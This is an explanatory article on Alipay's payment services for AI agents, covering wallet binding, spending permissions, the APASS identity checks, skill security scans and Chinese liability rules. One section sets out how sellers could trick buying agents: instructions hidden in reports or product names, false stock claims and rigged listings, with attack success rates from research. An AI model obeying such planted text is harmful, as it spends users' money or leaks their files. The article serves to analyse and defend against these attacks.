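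The three services Alipay announced in September are closer to what small sellers need. Vibe Pay, named after "vibe coding" (making software by describing it to an AI), lets sellers charge for the use of web pages and small apps built with AI. 李 compares it to a payment code on the door of one's own shop, which fits because the customer is a person and doesn't need a buying agent. A developer can thus sell the same service to people through a web page and to agents through a skill.

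With Skill Pay, the seller connects once and gets tools for pricing a skill, protecting it and collecting payment. A monthly subscription would suit the independent developer's weekly selection of AI tools, because the customer confirms once and the developer has a reason to keep the list up to date. The protection would matter more for the other four skills, but 李 doesn't explain how it works. If an agent must read a skill's instructions on the user's computer, the user can generally read and copy them too. Reliable protection would probably require keeping the valuable part on a server, as Alipay's demonstration shop does.

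Machine Pay, the automatic charge for each use announced in September, looks like a new name for Alipay's earlier pay-per-use service, or a further development of it. In May, Snyk found a permission called "machine_pay" in Alipay's onboarding skill. By July, 凤凰网科技 was describing pay-per-use as a service that automatically collected payment from agents for data services, digital content and computing power.

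Automatic payment is still the most valuable of these services for a seller of two-fen searches, because the seller would no longer lose sales when users did not bother to confirm a payment. The seller's income would then depend on how much users let their agents spend without asking.

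## What does the user authorise, and how does Alipay check it?

After an agent shows its user a payment link, Alipay's instructions require it to stop and wait until the user reports having paid. TechNode Global and bne IntelliNews both used the words "autonomous agents" in their headlines about Alipay's April 2026 launches. "Autonomous" fairly describes how the agent requests a price and collects the goods, but not how it pays.

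Between May and September, Alipay announced several ways for users to authorise payments in advance, from a small spending allowance to an order for an item that is still out of stock. Nobody looks at the price when these payments are made, so Alipay needs another way to tell whether the user wanted the purchase.

### Connecting a wallet to an agent

Before an agent can start any payment, its user must connect it to an Alipay account, which Alipay calls binding a wallet. Alipay's skill *支付宝支付服务开通和授权* (roughly, "opening and authorising the Alipay payment service") gives the steps.

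The user asks the agent to turn on payments. The agent uses alipay-bot to check for a connected wallet and applies for one if there isn't. Alipay returns a link and a QR code, which the user opens in the Alipay app to verify their identity and get an authorisation code. The user gives this code to the agent in their conversation, and the agent passes it to alipay-bot to complete the connection. The code shows Alipay that someone with access to the account can also give instructions to this agent.

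Alipay learns much less about the agent than about the user. The application has an optional field for the agent's name, which the agent takes from a setting or supplies itself. Nothing in these steps would stop a dishonest program from calling itself Claude Code.

Connecting a wallet does not authorise a purchase. If the user connects one during a purchase, the agent must not pay, but asks the user to start the payment again. The connection procedure has no step for setting a spending limit, a list of approved sellers or an end date. These controls would add little while the user approves every payment, but they matter a great deal once an agent can pay without asking.

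Two of Alipay's skills give contradictory instructions for new users. If the user has never opened a wallet for agent payments, alipay-bot returns the code 500. The wallet skill instructs the agent to then apply for a wallet, but version 1.0.7 of the skill for 402 payments instructs it to treat the code as a fault and end the purchase. A new user who first asks the agent to turn on payments would therefore have no trouble, but one who starts by buying a two-fen report might see only an error message.

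The agent cannot disconnect the wallet alone either. It can request a disconnection link, but the user has to open it and complete the disconnection. Users can also turn off agent payments in Alipay itself, which is the better option for anyone who no longer trusts the agent.

### Approving each purchase

In a 402 purchase, the user checks the order and pays in the Alipay app. Under Alipay's published instructions, this approval is almost the only sign Alipay receives that the user wants the purchase. Before payment, the agent sends Alipay the seller's bill and some technical details, such as the model and operating system, which the user may withhold. The user's original request stays in the conversation with the agent.

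If the user asked for a report on the AI industry and the agent picked one on the car industry, the bill would still pass Alipay's signature check. Only the user could catch the mistake, and they could do so more easily from a product name like "Car industry analysis, April" than from one like "Report 7", which doesn't mention the subject.

Alipay backed up this approval with 24-hour risk controls and account-protection coverage when it opened AI Pay to OpenClaw-type agents in April, according to TechRepublic's *Alipay Launches AI Payment Tools for Shopping Agents* (2026).

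Some independent evidence suggests that Alipay requires the same approval in its own assistant, Abao. In June, a reporter for 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily) asked Abao to add 50 yuan of credit to a phone and to order a chicken burger from McDonald's, as 李 described. For the burger, Abao opened the restaurant's mini-program, chose a nearby branch, put the burger in the basket and selected a way to collect it. Both times it stopped at the payment, which the reporter had to confirm by hand. Alipay told the newspaper that Abao does not touch users' money and that the user must personally confirm anything involving payment. The result matches Alipay's description, though the reporter tested only two purchases.

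Alibaba's Qwen AI glasses let a user confirm a payment without a phone, by looking at something while the glasses recognise the user's iris. This makes approval much faster, but it also makes it easier to approve a payment without reading the details, and reading them is how the user catches an agent's mistakes.

### What the user sees under wider permission

Alipay's products now let users approve every payment, give standing permission within limits, or authorise a purchase to be made when a condition is met. The table shows how a user might buy a 68-yuan bag of coffee beans under each. The beans and the amounts are made up, but the permissions follow Alipay's descriptions.

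| Permission | Before the purchase, the user | When the agent buys, the user |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every payment | Connects a wallet and asks for coffee beans | Sees the beans, the seller and the price of 68 yuan, and pays in the app |
| Standing permission within limits | Lets the agent make payments of up to 100 yuan by itself | Approves nothing, but can find the payment in the wallet's records |
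| Purchase when a condition is met | Picks the beans, sets a target price of 60 yuan and verifies their identity | Approves nothing; the order goes through when the price drops below 60 yuan |

Permission to buy when a condition is met can be much narrower than a spending limit, even though the user may be asleep when the agent buys. The user has already chosen the beans and the highest acceptable price, and has left only the timing open. With only a spending limit of 100 yuan, the agent could buy different beans or a kettle.

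A spending limit suits purchases that are too small and frequent to describe one by one, such as fifty web searches for a piece of research. A condition suits a product that the user can name but doesn't need today.

### From single approvals to standing permission

Before Alipay opened AI Pay to OpenClaw-type agents, it was already planning to let users authorise purchases in advance. In January 2026 it introduced the Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol (ACT), a framework for authorising and trusting purchases by agents. The first version had two payment modes, according to The Paypers' *Alipay rolls out the Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol in China*. With instant payment, the user talks to an AI and confirms each order, which suits takeaway food and daily shopping. With delegated authorisation, the user sets order times, spending limits and preferred merchants in advance, and the AI completes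 purchases without further instructions.

Alipay launched a form of delegated buying on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, in May. The Paypers' *Alipay AI Pay launches delegated purchasing on Taobao* uses a pair of leggings as an example. The shopper opens the AI assistant in the Taobao app, asks for leggings at a target price, picks a pair from the suggestions and verifies their identity through AI Pay. The assistant then tracks the price and places the order when it falls to the target. Each authorisation covers one purchase, so the assistant cannot buy a second pair if the price falls again.

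The Paypers compares this to an automatic payment for a utility bill, where the user also agrees beforehand and does nothing on the day. The risks are different, though, because a shopper who forgets the order may have bought other leggings in the meantime, while a household usually owes its electricity bill whether or not it remembers agreeing to automatic payment. An expiry date or a message shortly before the order goes through would reduce this problem, although a price that lasts only a few minutes might not leave time for a reply.

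The AI Wallet, which Alipay launched on 26 May, went further by allowing standing permission. In *China’s Alipay Launches World's First Personal AI Wallet for Agentic Shopping*, Chen quotes an Alipay official as saying that users can either approve each transaction by hand or set a small-payment limit within which the agent pays automatically. The wallet is part of the Alipay app. FashionUnited's *Alipay introduces artificial intelligence payment infrastructure* (2026) reports that users can manage an agent's tasks before and during payment and review its spending afterwards.

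Neither article gives the highest limit a user can set, or makes clear whether it applies to each payment or to a day's total. The distinction matters a lot for cheap services. An agent stuck in a loop that bought a two-fen search every second would spend 72 yuan an hour, or 1,728 yuan a day. A limit per payment would not stop it, because each payment is so small, but a daily limit of 20 yuan would stop it after 1,000 searches, in about 17 minutes. The user could see what had happened from the records, but only after the money had been spent.

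In September, Alipay added three kinds of advance order for online shopping, which 李 reported along with Machine Pay. AI周期购 (periodic purchase) lets the user authorise the agent to order a product at fixed intervals. AI帮你抢 (roughly, "AI grabs it for you") places an order when the price falls below the user's target, much as the Taobao assistant already did in May. AI帮你订 ("AI orders it for you") buys a product as soon as it goes on sale or comes back into stock.

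In a target-price order, the user knows the most they will pay but not when they will pay it. In a repeat order, the dates are set, but the price of coffee beans may rise between the first bag and the sixth. An order for a product that has not yet gone on sale could leave both the price and the date unknown, because the seller may not have announced a price. A careful user would want a maximum price on all three, but 李 mentions a maximum only for AI帮你抢.

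TechRepublic cites research by the consulting firm Accenture in which only 12% of consumers were willing to let agents handle payment choices. That figure isn't specific to China or to purchases of a few fen, where people have less to lose, but it suggests that Alipay was sensible to start with a small limit and single-use permissions.

Development has also been uneven. The Taobao service combines Alibaba's shop with Alibaba's language model, Qwen, so Alipay knows exactly which software is placing the order. An OpenClaw-type agent runs on the user's own computer with whatever skills the user has added. Version 1.0.7 of the 402 skill, which predates the AI Wallet, gives these agents no procedure for payments within a spending limit. An agent following it would stop and wait even if its user had allowed small payments, so it needs newer instructions to use Machine Pay or a spending limit.

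### The ACT protocol

If a user limits an agent to one bag of beans a month from a particular shop, the agent, the shop and Alipay all need to interpret that limit the same way. The ACT protocol is meant to give them a common language for such limits. It should also let a merchant connect once and accept orders from many agents.

Four of the five partners The Paypers names for the first version are Alibaba businesses: the Qwen app, Taobao Instant Commerce, the ticket seller Damai and Alibaba Cloud's Bailian platform. The fifth, Rokid, makes smart glasses. On 15 January, Qwen became the first platform to adopt the protocol, for food and drink orders.

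Version 2.0 followed in April. According to Alipay's July announcement of its AI open platform, the IIFAA, an industry alliance for online authentication, developed it with a broader group of more than 20 firms, including Alipay and the AI company Zhipu. The announcement is company publicity and describes the new version only as a framework for payment capabilities and trust between agents. It doesn't specify which fields a permission must contain, whether a permission has to expire or how a user can withdraw it.

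A shared format also doesn't enforce the permission. An agent could carry a correctly written permission for one bag of beans and still order ten, so the order has to be checked against the permission before the money moves. Alipay uses a system called APASS to do this.

### APASS and Know Your Agent

Ant Group launched APASS on 11 September 2026 at the Bund Summit, a technology conference in Shanghai. Banks must check who their customers are before opening accounts, a practice known as Know Your Customer. APASS follows an approach called Know Your Agent (KYA), which extends this practice to software that spends a customer's money. According to 财经网's *蚂蚁集团发布APASS，为智能体交易提供身份与风控服务* (2026), APASS is meant to establish who the agent is, whom it represents, what it may do and whether its behaviour can be trusted.

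APASS has an identity service and a risk-control service. Agents register an identity, which the system keeps verifying after registration. Repeated checks make sense because a user could switch the agent to another language model or install an unfamiliar skill, and it could then behave quite differently under the same name. The system also checks that the agent's intentions are safe and keeps evidence of what happened.

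李 explains that APASS can respond in three ways when an agent starts a payment through AI Pay. If the agent is trustworthy and the payment is within the user's authorisation, APASS lets the payment through. If there is doubt, it asks the user. If the agent has clearly exceeded its authority, it refuses the payment and keeps a traceable record.

A user might allow an agent to buy one bag of coffee beans a month, for up to 70 yuan, from a named shop. An order for one bag at 68 yuan from that shop should go through, but an order for ten bags should fail. If the shop has replaced its 500-gram bag with a 400-gram one at the same price, the system should probably ask the user, since the order meets the terms of the permission but may not be what the user wants.

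Quantities, prices, dates and sellers are easy for a computer to compare. The smaller bag is harder to catch, because the system has to notice a change that the permission doesn't mention. Alipay has not published the rules by which APASS decides that a payment is doubtful, or how often it gets this wrong. If the system asked the user to confirm just one payment in a hundred, an agent that bought fifty searches for each research task would interrupt its user on average about once every two tasks. Asking much less often would let more unwanted purchases through.

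财经网 reported that APASS covered more than one million agents from 442 providers at its launch, and that more than 50 institutions were helping to develop it. That is an average of more than 2,200 agents per provider, so most of the agents probably come from companies that run large numbers of them and can register them in bulk. The figures do not show how many individually run OpenClaw-type agents have a verified identity, and these are the agents Alipay would know least about without one.

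The checks would be more useful if other payment companies recognised them. Otherwise an agent that Alipay has verified might have to be verified again when it buys from a shop that accepts only cards. In September, Ant International, Visa and Mastercard were just starting to develop a way for their KYA systems to work together, according to TechNode's *Ant International, Visa and Mastercard develop Know-Your-Agent framework for AI payments* (2026).

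### The wallet agent

Even a verified agent that stays within its limits can buy the wrong thing. Li Jiajia, co-president of Ant's digital payment business, said in May that identifying what a user really wants to buy was one of the biggest challenges in AI payment, according to Chen. Payment companies need to verify a user's intentions to make payments safe and convenient, but privacy and limits on data sharing keep them from fully knowing those intentions.

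Alipay plans to solve this with the wallet agent, a second agent that oversees the purchase. In 李's coffee example, Qwen works out what to order and where. The wallet agent then checks whether the order matches the user's request and whether Qwen stayed within its authority, and works out how much the user should finally pay. If the user asked for an iced latte for under 20 yuan and Qwen ordered a hot one for 18, a spending limit would not catch the mistake, but the wallet agent might.

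The wallet agent was still a plan when Alipay described it on 11 September. TechNode's *Alipay to launch an AI wallet agent for trusted AI payments* (2026) reported that it would use APASS and support Vibe Pay, Skill Pay, Machine Pay and the new shopping orders. There were no reports of its release by early December, and Alipay has published no tests of how well it recognises what a user wants.

Part of the difficulty is getting the user's request to the wallet agent. This should be fairly simple with Qwen, whose owner, Alibaba, already works closely with Alipay. With an OpenClaw-type agent, the request may be in a private chat on the user's own computer, mixed in with messages about work, family or health. The user could let Alipay read the conversation, which would give the wallet agent good evidence but considerably reduce the user's privacy. Alternatively, the shopping agent could send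 a short summary of the request. That would keep the rest of the conversation private, but the wallet agent would then be checking the shopping agent's purchase against that agent's own account of the request. If the shopping agent had misunderstood the user or been tricked, the summary could contain the same error as the order.

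## How could an agent be tricked into paying?

An agent that shops for its user has to read what sellers write, which lets a dishonest seller attempt a prompt injection. In this attack, an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent will follow them. This can work because a language model receives its user's request, its skills and a seller's web page as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the person talking to the agent types the malicious text, from indirect injection, where the agent finds it in something like a product description.

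Indirect injection is the greater worry for people who buy through Alipay, because their agents read text written by strangers. When an agent buys the two-fen industry report in 量子位's example, the seller writes both the bill and the report, and could hide instructions to the agent in either.

The agent saves the bill without decoding it, which reduces the risk that the bill could trick it. But the order Alipay returns contains the product and seller names in readable form, and a seller could try to put an instruction in a product name. Alipay may well screen these names, but its public skill sets no limit on their length or wording.

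The report gives a dishonest seller far more room to hide instructions, since it can run to many pages and the model receives the text before passing it on. In a report the user has paid for, the seller might plant instructions to buy another report or to send a file from the user's computer to an outside address. Confirming each payment would help prevent the second purchase but not the theft of the file, and an OpenClaw-type agent may have access to documents worth far more than a few fen.

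### Why the security scans disagree

Four services scanned Alipay's skill for 402 payments between April and June 2026, with results ranging from safe to high risk.

On 20 April, a ClawHub scan using the language model gpt-5-mini rated version 1.0.7 of Alipay's skill "benign" with medium confidence. ClawHub still advised users not to install the skill unless they trusted the source of the payment program it downloads. On 27 April, Snyk rated a copy of the skill on skills.sh high risk, and on 1 May it rated another copy there medium risk. Gen Agent Trust Hub scanned each copy on the same day as Snyk and rated both safe.

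Snyk raised three medium-level concerns about both copies: the skill takes in bills from arbitrary sellers, installs an outside program and gives the agent direct access to money. It also reported a high-level concern about the first copy only, for insecure handling of credentials. It said the model has to repeat payment links and payment proofs and put them into later commands, where they could leak. The model does handle the links, but probably not the proofs, at least in version 1.0.7. Snyk doesn't explain why this finding was missing four days later. The two copies may have differed, or the scanner may have rated similar text differently.

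Snyk and Gen drew opposite conclusions from the same download. Snyk considered it a risk because outside code would run on the user's computer. Gen considered it a point for Alipay because the skill fixes the program's version and requires an integrity check, and Gen had given the other copy of Alipay's skill the same credit in May. They disagreed because Snyk was mostly listing what could go wrong, while Gen was checking whether the skill took sensible precautions. Almost any payment skill would receive Snyk's three medium findings, since it has to accept bills, run payment software and handle money. But Snyk overstates the agent's power by describing it as "direct financial execution authority", because the user still has to pay in the Alipay app.

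Scanners often disagree like this. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared three other scanners on 67,453 skills. Of the skills that any scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by just one, and only 0.69% of the whole collection was flagged by all three. According to the paper, a warning from one of them, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, often indicates how much damage a skill could do rather than any abuse.

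*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners, including Snyk's and Gen's, on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but all five flagged only 33. Across all the study's skills.sh results, Gen failed 13.76% of skills and Snyk failed 7.69%, so Gen did not pass Alipay's skill simply because it passes nearly everything.

On 7 June, the skill directory agentskill.sh gave Alipay's skill a security score of 68 out of 100, partly because its scanner flagged two of the skill's own safeguards. The scanner wrongly reported one critical problem, an "eval" function call that could run arbitrary code. In several programming languages, eval runs text as code, which is dangerous if an outsider can choose the text. The flagged line is part of a warning that tells the agent to stop if the payment program's output contains signs of an attack, and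 "eval(" is one of the examples given. The scanner apparently matched those characters without taking the rest of the sentence into account. Its seven minor findings were all for web addresses, and one of those was the rule that paid content must have an encrypted address.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found many similar mistakes in a check of 2,790 findings behind false alarms. The most common kind, at 36%, concerned access to credentials or local data. In one case, a scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending an access key back to the service that had issued it. The best scanner tested wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless skills and missed 7.0% of malicious ones. The study left out Snyk's and Gen's scanners because their code is not public, so their error rates could be higher or lower.

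Even a perfect scan of the skill would not test the main danger, because the scanners read Alipay's instructions, while a malicious report reaches the agent later, from a seller. Someone would have to run the agent with hostile bills and content to find out how it responds.

### What Alipay's safeguards stop

The skill has a safeguard against each of the more obvious risks.

| Risk | Safeguard | What it stops | What it leaves open |
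|---|---|---|---|
| A tampered payment program | Fixed version and integrity hash | Altered packages and malicious updates | Imitation skills and programs already on the computer |
| Hidden commands in a seller's data | Strict formats for file names, addresses and transaction numbers | Data that the computer would run as a command | Instructions in ordinary language |
| A fake payment page | Links must lead to Alipay's domains | Look-alike websites | Dishonest sellers with real Alipay accounts |
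| Misuse of a payment link | Expiry after about five minutes; link tied to one user | Later use, or use by someone else | A bad order that the user pays at once |
| Payment without the user | Payment in the user's own app | An agent that tries to pay alone | Careless approval, or a genuine bill for a worthless service |

The payment program, alipay-bot, comes from npm, a public library of JavaScript software. Alipay fixes the version at 1.0.0 and gives its hash, a code computed from the package's contents that changes if anyone alters them. The agent must compare this hash with the one npm lists and refuse to install the program if they differ. However, if alipay-bot is already on the computer, the agent skips both the installation and the hash check, so it would not catch a fake program already installed under the same name.

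The hash also helps only if the user has the genuine skill, because the maker of an imitation could include the hash of a different program. Imitations are a realistic concern, since Koc and colleagues cite an audit by Koi Research that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub. Holzbauer and colleagues also found 121 listed skills whose abandoned GitHub addresses a stranger could have taken over. Getting the skill from Alipay's own GitHub page is therefore at least as important as checking the hash.

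The rules on file names and addresses guard against a more traditional attack, in which a value with the wrong punctuation could end one of the commands the agent types and start another. Alipay allows only letters, digits and a few harmless symbols in file names, and puts values in quotation marks so the computer treats them as plain text. The ready-made retry command for failed signatures leaves out the quotation marks, so the agent has to rely on checking the values before running it.

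The skill leaves most of these checks to the language model, and a prompt injection that can make the model ignore its user may also make it ignore a rule about web domains. The alipay-bot program may repeat some of the checks, which would make them much more dependable, but there is no mention of this in the skill. Alipay's check of the seller's signature and the payment in the user's app are stronger safeguards because neither depends on the model following its rules.

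None of this stops a registered seller from issuing a genuine bill for a useless report. The seller only has to get the agent to choose its service, which may not require a prompt injection. *Toolflation* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents wrote the descriptions of sellers' tools. The agents exaggerated what the tools could do, even though their instructions were neutral, and buyers ended up with unanswered questions. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) studies how ordinary sales copy affects agents' choices, and cites a survey of 856 tools in which 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one quality problem.

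Manipulated listings can often sway an agent's choice of seller. In tests of a catalogue for x402 services, *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* found that agents chose a server with a specially written listing 71.8% of the time. When the catalogue was flooded with five fake sellers, agents chose one of them 60.2% of the time. Agents can also search Alipay's service marketplace for sellers. A signature on the bill doesn't keep misleading or duplicate listings out of the marketplace, so Alipay has to do that separately.

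### Experiments on buying agents

In the broadest experiment on manipulated buying agents, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers built a simulated market of fictional customers and businesses. The customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors, talked to the businesses' agents and paid. In one set of tests, a business added false credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or one of two kinds of prompt injection to its description. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments it received.

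How well the tactics worked depended heavily on the model behind the buying agent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of them. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the manipulative business usually received an average of less than one payment out of three, although strong prompt injection raised Gemini's average to 1.6 in the restaurant market. With the older GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often sent every payment to the manipulative business.

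All the models also favored the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and the third offer hardly ever. A dishonest seller might therefore gain more by replying quickly than by lying. This matters less when an agent already has a particular seller's skill and asks only that seller for a bill, but it could matter a great deal when an agent asks several sellers for prices.

Two other studies tested Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which records a purchase in digitally signed documents. Debi and colleagues built a shopping agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. The agent ranked the products sensibly in ten trials with honest descriptions, but when the researchers hid an instruction in one product's description, it ranked that product first in ten out of ten trials. In another ten trials, the researchers played a malicious user and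 twice got the agent to reveal someone else's data. The trials were few and covered a single shopping task, but the ten-out-of-ten result is unlikely to be due to chance.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) went much further with Google's unmodified sample software. It tested a version in which the user is supposed to confirm the basket, which makes it a closer comparison for Alipay's 402 payments. The table shows the paper's three main attacks on Google's small Flash-Lite models and how each would apply to Alipay.

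| Effect of the seller's text | Success | In a 402 purchase through Alipay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looks up another user's payment methods | 90% of 50 scenarios | No close equivalent, because the user pays from their own account in the app |
| Agent puts a wrong item, price or payee in the basket | 56% of 50 | The agent can't change the signed bill, but the seller can bill for something it didn't advertise |
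| Agent picks a more expensive product | 73.3% of 90 | Possible, and the bill would be correct |

The researchers improved the wording over three rounds. The first two rates are from the last round, up from 32% and 14% at the start. A persistent attacker can achieve these rates, but a first attempt would probably do worse.

The third attack is the most relevant to Alipay. It gives the agent a false statement, such as that the cheaper product is no longer available, rather than an instruction. A model trained to ignore instructions from untrusted sources may still act on a false claim about stock. The attack succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time on seventeen Google models, and 41.1% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Claude Opus 5 almost always resisted: the attack succeeded 1.2% of the time, because the model checked the claim or declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand.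 In a related test with 32 scenarios, the Chinese model Kimi K3 acted on the false claim 3.1% of the time. So a user's risk may depend more on which model runs the agent than on anything in Alipay's skill.

Louck and colleagues also tried false claims on Google's own consumer assistant. The assistant rejected the strongest claim in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but followed the same sentence in all twelve trials when it found it on a web page. An agent buying through Alipay also gets sellers' claims from outside the chat. Signed records don't help with this. In *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of AP2, Aviv (2026) also concluded that valid signatures don't show that a purchase reflects what the user wanted if someone manipulated the agent beforehand.

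### Would the user notice?

None of these success rates measures how often money was stolen. Louck and colleagues tested software that expects a user to confirm the basket, but no real users took part. The 73.3% is how often the agent recommended the wrong product, and an attentive user might have rejected many of those recommendations.

The order in the Alipay app can reveal a wrong price or subject, but it helps much less when the agent has wrongly dismissed a cheaper report, because the order doesn't show the alternatives. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes this as a general problem with approving agents' actions, because the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. It also cites research that found people rarely notice when someone uses a compromised agent to deceive them.

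Louck and colleagues propose asking the user whenever the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest suitable one. This rule would have caught all 68 manipulated baskets they tried it on. It also interrupted all 16 honest purchases in which the user wanted the more expensive product but had not given a budget, but none of the 8 in which the user had given one. Alipay could show a similar warning, but it would need to know which other products the agent had considered, and the agent doesn't send that information with the bill.

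People also stop reading confirmation requests when they get too many. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both regard this "approval fatigue" as a core weakness of asking users to confirm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of these incidents. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request contained too little information for the user to judge it.

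Users may not notice their own lapses in checking an agent's work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that this happened often in its interviews and observations with 12 people. Most of this evidence comes from programming and office work, and people are probably more careful when a payment app opens and asks for money. They are unlikely to stay careful through fifty searches at two fen each, but a mistake there costs very little.

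The experimental results apply more directly to a standing allowance, where the user doesn't check each payment. A manipulated agent could spend the user's money until it reached a limit or Alipay's APASS checks stopped it. Louck and colleagues' results give some idea of which limits would help. A list of approved payees blocked all 634 attempts to redirect a payment to another seller, and a price ceiling at the requested price blocked all 534 inflated prices. But the ceiling let through all 597 unwanted extras that a seller bundled in without raising the total.

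Price ceilings also have to be tight. A ceiling set close to the expected price blocked every attempt to sell the user a more expensive product, but a generous budget for the whole category did not. An allowance of 100 yuan per payment would be far more than an agent needs to buy two-fen reports. A ceiling of a few fen per report, a daily total and a short list of sellers would protect the user much better and still let the agent do its work.

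## Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly?

In mainland China, users will usually bear the cost of an honest mistake by their agent. Sellers are responsible for what they deliver, and Alipay is most exposed when it carries out a payment that the user never authorised. These are interpretations of general law. When the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, it noted in its release, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), that China had no dedicated AI law yet. The court left open the questions on which it saw no consensus. In *涉AI换脸拟声、“AI幻觉”侵权等，最高法发布首个人工智能纠纷案件裁判规则*, 刘 (2026) reported that the court's vice-president, Tao Kaiyuan, said the opinions could not cover every type of AI case. The article's outline of the opinions has no part on agents' payments.

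| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the user | The user | A right to return the goods, or a payment outside the user's permission |
| An outsider manipulates the agent | Alipay, if the payment counts as unauthorised; otherwise the user | Proof that the user was at fault |
| The seller delivers nothing usable | The seller | A seller that nobody can find |
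| The user approves a payment after being misled | The seller, if it did the misleading | A deception by someone else that the seller knew nothing about |

### Which rules apply

The main statute is the *Electronic Commerce Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018). Under Article 48, a contract made through an "automatic information system" binds the parties who use the system. A user therefore can't escape a purchase just because software placed the order. The legislators were probably thinking of systems that follow fixed rules, but the article makes no exception for software that chooses between products.

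Lawyers can reach the same result by comparing the agent with a human representative. Under the Civil Code, what a representative does within its authority binds the person it represents. *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026), a legal commentary from the news outlet Yicai, applies this rule to a user who asks an agent to book a window seat from Beijing to Hangzhou, and treats the booking as the user's own act. This is only an analogy, since the agent is not a legal person. The commentary is mainly about agents' access to data in apps, and it concedes that a broad authorisation may not match a particular task. In May, the internet regulator and two ministries defined agents as a form of AI products and services, as quoted by 赵 (2026) in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*. Under that definition, too, the responsible party has to be a person or company behind the agent.

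Some sellers might argue that the E-Commerce Law doesn't cover them, because the Chinese text of Article 2 excludes online news, audio and video programmes, publishing and cultural products. The law clearly covers a coffee order and probably covers a web search, but an industry report could count as publishing. The Civil Code would still apply to the report's seller, and it has its own rules on contracts and online delivery. Article 2 also excludes financial products and services, but this exclusion can hardly cover Alipay's handling of an ordinary purchase, because the law has five articles on electronic payment.

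The most specific rules are in a convention on agents' payments that the Payment and Clearing Association of China issued on 24 August 2026, under the central bank's guidance. *严防越权支付行为，探索建立KYA机制！智能体支付应用自律公约正式出台* (张, 2026) reports that the convention makes the payment service provider responsible for the safety of the user's account, transactions and money. *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地* (杜, 2026) reports that it also applies to members that do acquiring. It therefore covers both Alipay AI Pay and the receiving product.

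Xinhua's *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》* (2026) calls the convention "soft" self-regulation. A user probably can't sue Alipay merely for breaking it, but a court could use it to judge how much care a payment company should take. Central bank deputy governor Lu Lei said in August that existing dispute procedures assume a person makes the final decision and do not suit payments that agents start (吴雨, *当AI帮人决策“买单”，如何筑牢支付安全底线*, 2026).

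### The agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose a user asks for decaffeinated coffee beans, the agent picks ordinary ones for 68 yuan, and the user pays in the Alipay app without noticing. The seller has done nothing wrong and the contract is binding. Article 55 requires users to check the amount and payee before issuing a payment instruction, and makes the payment company liable for errors in the instruction unless it proves it did not cause them. Here the amount and payee were both correct, so Alipay owes the user nothing.

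The user's best remedy may be to return the beans unopened. The Consumer Protection Law gives people who buy goods online seven days to return most of them without giving a reason. The same right helps someone who sets a target price for leggings on Taobao and forgets about it. The identity check for such an order would give Alipay good evidence that the shopper authorised it, but the shopper can still return the leggings.

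The right to return does not cover digital goods that the buyer has downloaded. If the agent buys a report on the car industry instead of one on the AI industry, the seller can normally keep the two fen. A web search is a service, so there is nothing to return. The Consumer Protection Law also covers only purchases for personal use, so it would not cover a one-person company buying market data for its work.

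Under the Civil Code, someone who acted under a serious misunderstanding can also ask a court or arbitrator to cancel the contract, normally within 90 days of discovering the mistake. If the contract is cancelled, each side returns what it received, and a party at fault may have to compensate the other. This remedy is impractical for a purchase as small as a two-fen report. A court might well accept a wrong flight booking as a serious misunderstanding, but the user would probably have to cover the seller's losses because they chose the agent that made the mistake.

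Article 50 requires sellers to let users correct input errors before submitting an order. 刘美 (2024) explains in *论电子商务经营者的信息义务* that the article is meant to prevent mistakes when people form contracts electronically. The order page in the Alipay app gives users a chance to stop. Machine Pay has no such pause, so the seller would have to argue that the user had this chance when setting the permission, or that the agent's own check was enough. The article does not settle which argument is right.

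If the agent exceeds its authority, for example by ordering ten bags of beans when the user has allowed one a month, the order does not bind the user under the Civil Code's rules on representation. The exceptions are when the user accepts the order or the seller had good reason to believe the agent had permission. When the user is not bound, a human representative would be liable to the seller, but software has no money to pay. The user can seek compensation from Alipay, because Article 57 makes the payment company liable for unauthorised payments unless it proves that the user was at fault. The convention also requires members to carry out payments as authorised and to prevent any that exceed what the user authorised.

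The user's claim therefore depends on the conditions in the permission. If the only condition is a limit of 100 yuan and the agent buys an unwanted kettle for 90 yuan, the user has authorised that purchase, even though it was a poor one.

Recovering the money from the agent's maker would be harder. Under the court's opinions, someone harmed by AI generally has to show that the defendant was at fault, unless a statute provides otherwise. *规则转译：人工智能纠纷的司法适配逻辑* (孙, 2026) lists factors that courts should consider, including how autonomous and transparent the system is and whether its maker could technically have prevented the harm. A single misreading would do little to prove fault, because every language model makes some mistakes. The maker would be in a much weaker position if it knew that its agent often ordered too many items and did nothing about it.

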